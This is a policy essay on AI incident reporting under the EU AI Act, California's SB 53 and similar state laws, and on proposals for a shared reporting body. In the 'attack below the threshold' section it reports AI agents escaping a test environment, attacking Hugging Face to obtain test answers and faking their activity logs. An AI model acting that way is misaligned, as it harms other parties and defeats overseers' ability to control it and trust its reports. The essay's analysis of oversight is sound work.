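The AI Act's main reporting duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, grades students or scores people for credit, and AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor these systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer, which the Act calls the provider, and then the national authority that supervises the market. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell both and stop using the system. Article 73 gives the developer up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

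A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category is broad, so a hiring tool that illegally discriminates could qualify even if nobody is injured. But the duty to report it would fall on the employer, which would be reporting its own discrimination.

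These duties have little practical effect yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

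Article 85 of the EU AI Act, on complaints, has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account but has no deadline for replying. But an AI system can fail without anyone infringing the Act, so a man who poisons himself by following a chatbot's advice, for example, may have no grounds for a complaint under Article 85.

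Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A new case like the bromide poisoning might well qualify, because the definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm to health. But OpenAI could report the case only after learning of it, and the Act does not require the patient's doctor to tell the company.

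### California's law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
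- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

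Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, through a portal on the state's website (*Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Most AI laws offer outsiders less than this, but the office "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. Under the law, a report should contain the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The law does not list the model's name or version. A school could not look up what other schools had reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

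SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees of the developer whose job involves managing these risks. It doesn't protect doctors or teachers who report a model. With each new frontier model, developers must publish a way for people to contact them, but the law doesn't require them to reply.

It is unclear whether the portal has received any reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, asked about this at a hearing on 10 August 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave no number, according to a transcript from CalMatters. He said the state was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents that the companies had disclosed voluntarily. The first figures should come in an annual summary that the office must produce from January 2027. Companies could be complying with the law even if the portal is empty,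 since so few events qualify.

### An attack below the threshold

An outsider discovered the incident that has tested SB 53 most seriously so far. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Hugging Face could see the break-in, but OpenAI provided the details of how it began. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part, and that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

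Snow told the August hearing that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. Arnold and Llerena were less certain. They ruled out three of the law's four categories because nobody had been hurt and the damage was limited, but thought the fourth might apply if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI, but it does not settle whether the attack showed such a risk.

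Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a company work out what an incident means before it has to report it, although reports are meant to help the government work that out. They would require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, but an attack on another company by agents that nobody had told to attack it is not routine.

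Arnold and Llerena found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, so they will have the same gap when they take effect at the start of 2027. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

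California may widen its definition. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement of 18 November, recommends more incident reporting and letting the state order the emergency shutdown of a model. These recommendations are not law, and the announcement does not list the incidents that companies would have to report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, likewise concludes that California still has to make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents.

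### What the definitions leave out

Three failures from hospitals, courts and schools show how much these laws miss.

| Failure | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Older US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI scribe records the wrong dose | Only if the scribe counts as high-risk and the patient is seriously harmed | No | Only if the scribe counts as a medical device |
| A chatbot invents a court case | No | No | No duty to report, though a judge can punish the lawyer |
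| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | No, because separate vehicle laws apply | No | No, unless there is a crash |

The scribe's error would almost certainly fall outside the state laws even if the patient died, because a wrong dose is not a theft of model weights or, in any ordinary sense, a loss of control. If the same fault killed a hundred patients at a hundred hospitals, the deaths would probably still not count as a catastrophe, because the definition requires a single incident and one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

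In Europe, an AI scribe that only writes notes may not be a medical device, and if it is one, most reports about it will be made under existing medical device law. The AI Act treats AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not a chatbot that a litigant uses to write a brief.

SB 53 is meant to warn of catastrophes, so it reasonably leaves out reports of made-up court cases. Thousands of such reports would not help an office watching for stolen model weights. But no other American law collects them for general-purpose AI either.

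### Incident databases

Several organisations already collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database publishes incidents that people submit, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers headlines from around the world. Most entries come from the news and may concern any AI system. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software despite a ban. That complaint is about the police, and the software may have worked perfectly.

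Such databases are good at showing the range of things that can go wrong. They cannot show that version 8 of a particular AI scribe has started to get doses wrong, because a wrong dose that a doctor corrects never makes the news. The number of entries of each type depends as much on what journalists cover as on how AI fails.

### Three proposals

Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports about a single system so that they can be combined. Anyone the system affects can describe a specific experience with it. An administrator decides in advance what pattern will lead to action and pools the reports over time. For an AI scribe, the pattern might be repeated errors with drugs that patients must take on a schedule, and the action might be a warning to clinicians and a request to the developer.

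The administrator could be the developer, a deployer or a third party. A developer knows when it released each update and can repair the fault itself, but it can also define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. A deployer such as a hospital can't change the model, but it can pressure its supplier and change how its staff use the model. A third party such as a regulator or charity knows little beyond what the reports contain, but it can go to the press or the courts.

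Two projects show what third parties have achieved. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of those videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which pools data on rideshare drivers' earnings, helped drivers to organise and led to legislation. Both projects measured something chosen in advance, which is easier than finding a fault that nobody expected.

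In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and co-authors (2025) draw on software security, where researchers who find a flaw often tell the company privately and give it time to fix it. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith. They also want a way to send a report to every company it concerns, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

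Gailmard and co-authors (2025) propose adverse-event reporting for AI, similar to the systems used in public health and transport. Dai and colleagues credit them with the fullest analysis of how those systems work and the organisational problems regulators and companies would face in setting one up.

The proposals suit different failures. Flaw disclosure suits a case where a researcher can make a chatbot recommend bromide on demand, because the developer needs only the prompt and a hundred more reports would add little. A delusion that developed over three weeks of conversation is harder to reproduce, and one case does not show whether the person would have become ill anyway, so investigators need a pattern across many reports. Flaw disclosure also requires someone to know that there is a flaw, and patients and job applicants often do not.

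### Answering complaints and looking for patterns

Two American systems show what an administrator can do with reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which must respond. Officials who monitor vaccine reports look for patterns instead of trying to resolve each case.

Dai and colleagues see a drawback in the bureau's emphasis on individual replies, but they overstate it when they write that, to their knowledge, insights from its complaints have never led to further enforcement or legislation. The bureau has long said that it uses complaints to guide its supervision and enforcement. In 2017, for example, it ordered Mastercard and the prepaid-card company UniRush to pay $13 million over a breakdown that had cut customers off from their money, after hundreds of them had complained to the bureau. The breakdown had also been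 in the news, so the complaints were part of the case but may not have started it.

Their broader point still holds, because forwarding a complaint can get one customer a refund while the practice behind it continues. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the bureau's complaints together.

AI oversight would probably need both to resolve individual reports and to identify causes they share. People are more likely to report a second time if the first report got an answer, and a patient with another person's diagnosis in her record needs it corrected now, even if such errors are rare. But a developer could resolve forty complaints without telling anyone that they had the same cause.

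### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI scribe, a school district uses a tutoring app, and a local court receives documents that people wrote with a chatbot. All three products run on the same model, and its developer releases a new version that tends to make up missing details. The scribe adds doses the doctor never mentioned, the tutoring app invents quotations from a novel the class is reading, and the chatbot attributes made-up passages to real court judgments. Each institution thinks the problem is specific to the product it deals with.

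The three report to a shared body independent of the developer. This body might be a nonprofit with legal backing or part of a regulator. It collects the following information.

| Information | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Product, date, and a code attached to the AI's answer | Reporting institution |
| The request and the answer, with names removed | Reporting institution |
| What was wrong, and how the institution knows | Reporting institution |
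| Any harm that followed | Reporting institution |
| Whether a routine check or chance revealed the error | Reporting institution |
| Number of uses in the past month | Hospital and school district |
| Model version behind each code | Developer |
| Each version's share of use, by product | Developer |

The code identifies the model, as number plates identified vehicles in Austin. A teacher doesn't need to know which company's model the app uses, because the developer can look up the code and supply the version. The companies that make the scribe and the app would have to pass the code on, which the hospital and the district could require in their contracts. The court has no contract, and text pasted into a brief loses its code, but a judge who finds an invented quotation could order the person who filed the brief to produce the original conversation. The court also doesn't know how many of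 its documents people wrote with AI, so it has to rely on the developer's figures to count uses.

Privacy is a serious objection, because the reports concern patients and children. The oversight body mostly needs the few lines that contain the error, so the hospital can keep the full record and show it to an investigator if necessary. Removing names does not always hide a person's identity, especially in a small town with one case of a rare disease, so the body should publish totals and short descriptions instead of the reports.

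The body needs only percentages from developers, so it can answer them when they object that usage figures are trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need clear rules on confidentiality, but they point out how much outside experts contributed to understanding the Hugging Face attack once the facts were public. It is reasonable to keep a security flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, but if every report stayed secret indefinitely, as California's exemption allows, a second hospital could not learn what the first had found.

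#### When the body acts

A single report of a death or serious injury goes to an investigator within one working day. For less serious errors, the body waits for a pattern. Suppose it receives 40 reports of invented details in a month, and the new version accounts for a quarter of use at each institution.

| Institution | Reports | Concerning the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 18 | 11 |
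| School district | 14 | 8 |
| Court | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 24 |

The new version accounts for 60 per cent of the reports and 25 per cent of the use, so its share of reports is 2.4 times its share of use. People may be more suspicious of a new version, and the body assumes this makes them at most 1.5 times as likely as average to report its errors. Dividing 2.4 by 1.5 gives 1.6, which suggests that the new version fails at least 60 per cent more often than average, and about twice as often as the older ones. With only 40 reports, the true figure could be much lower.

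A betting-based sequential test that allows for that difference in reporting and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would raise an alarm on the 40 reports combined, but not on any single institution's reports. The hospital, with 18 reports, comes closest, but its evidence is only about a quarter as strong as the test requires.

The codes also help guard against false reports, because the developer can confirm that its model produced the answer. But someone could still provoke a bad answer on purpose and report it as an accident. The body can check for this more easily than an open website could, because it knows which institutions are reporting and can ask to see the original record. If it later accepts reports from the public, it should probably analyse them separately.

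#### What the developer must do

After an alarm, the developer has three working days to acknowledge it and 15 days to report whether it can reproduce the fault, which versions and products have it, how many similar answers appear in its logs, and what it will do and by when. If the developer decides to do nothing, it must give its reasons, as NHTSA must when it denies a petition. The body publishes the developer's response and sends each reporting institution a reply.

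The third question matters most to everyone who did not report. The developer may find that the same fault has affected 300 other hospitals, and the body can then warn them. If the developer cannot search private conversations or has deleted them, it should say so and test the model on similar requests instead.

A voluntary body could ask these questions but could not require answers. Hospitals and school districts could make answering a condition of their contracts, though a small district has little bargaining power. A law would be more reliable, and it would need to let the body demand further documents. Arnold and Llerena observe of the state laws that officials cannot learn from a date and a brief summary how an incident happened or whether the company should have foreseen it. They suggest that a company dealing with an urgent problem could send a short notice first and the details later,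 which would suit this design too.

#### Checking the repair

When reports stop after the developer announces a repair, the repair may have worked, or people may have grown tired of reporting. The hospital therefore checks 300 randomly chosen notes from before the repair and 300 from after it against recordings of the visits. If it finds invented doses in 12 of the first 300 and none of the second, the rate has fallen from about 4 per cent to probably under 1 per cent. The school district can run a similar check on the tutoring app. The body should also withhold some of the reported examples from the developer and use them to test the repair, because a developer that has seen every example can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

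This check takes longer than the reporting. The Swiss hospitals needed eight minutes per report, so 40 reports would take a little over five hours. If comparing a note with its recording takes ten minutes, 600 notes would take 100 hours. Small hospitals cannot spare that much staff time, but a few large ones could do the check for everyone who uses the product, and a levy on developers could pay for it. The money should pass through the shared body, so that no hospital depends on the company whose product it is checking.

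A levy also partly answers the objection that the design makes teachers and nurses do unpaid testing for some of the world's richest companies. Dai and colleagues see reporting more as a right. They compare it to citizens' ability to object between elections to what their government does, and argue that people who live with an AI system deserve to have their concerns taken seriously. Whether reporting is a burden or a right depends largely on whether the developer has to respond and whether it still has to look for faults itself. A law that created the shared body should therefore keep the developer's own duties to test and monitor its models. Otherwise the developer could treat a month without reports as evidence of safety.

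#### Harm that happens too fast

The design is slow. In the example, raising the alarm takes a month and getting an answer takes up to 15 days more. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within five days of starting to release it, and many developers will have replaced a faulty version before 40 reports arrive. The body could set a lower threshold for errors that might injure someone, but that would cause more false alarms. Even then, several people would have to notice the error and report it, so the design works best for faults that persist and do limited harm each time.

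Local reporting would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were already inside the victim's systems by the time it could have filed a report. Reports would also come too late if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, since the first clear one might come from a hospital already treating victims. For dangers like these, the developer has to test the model before release, monitor it during internal use and be able to shut it down immediately.
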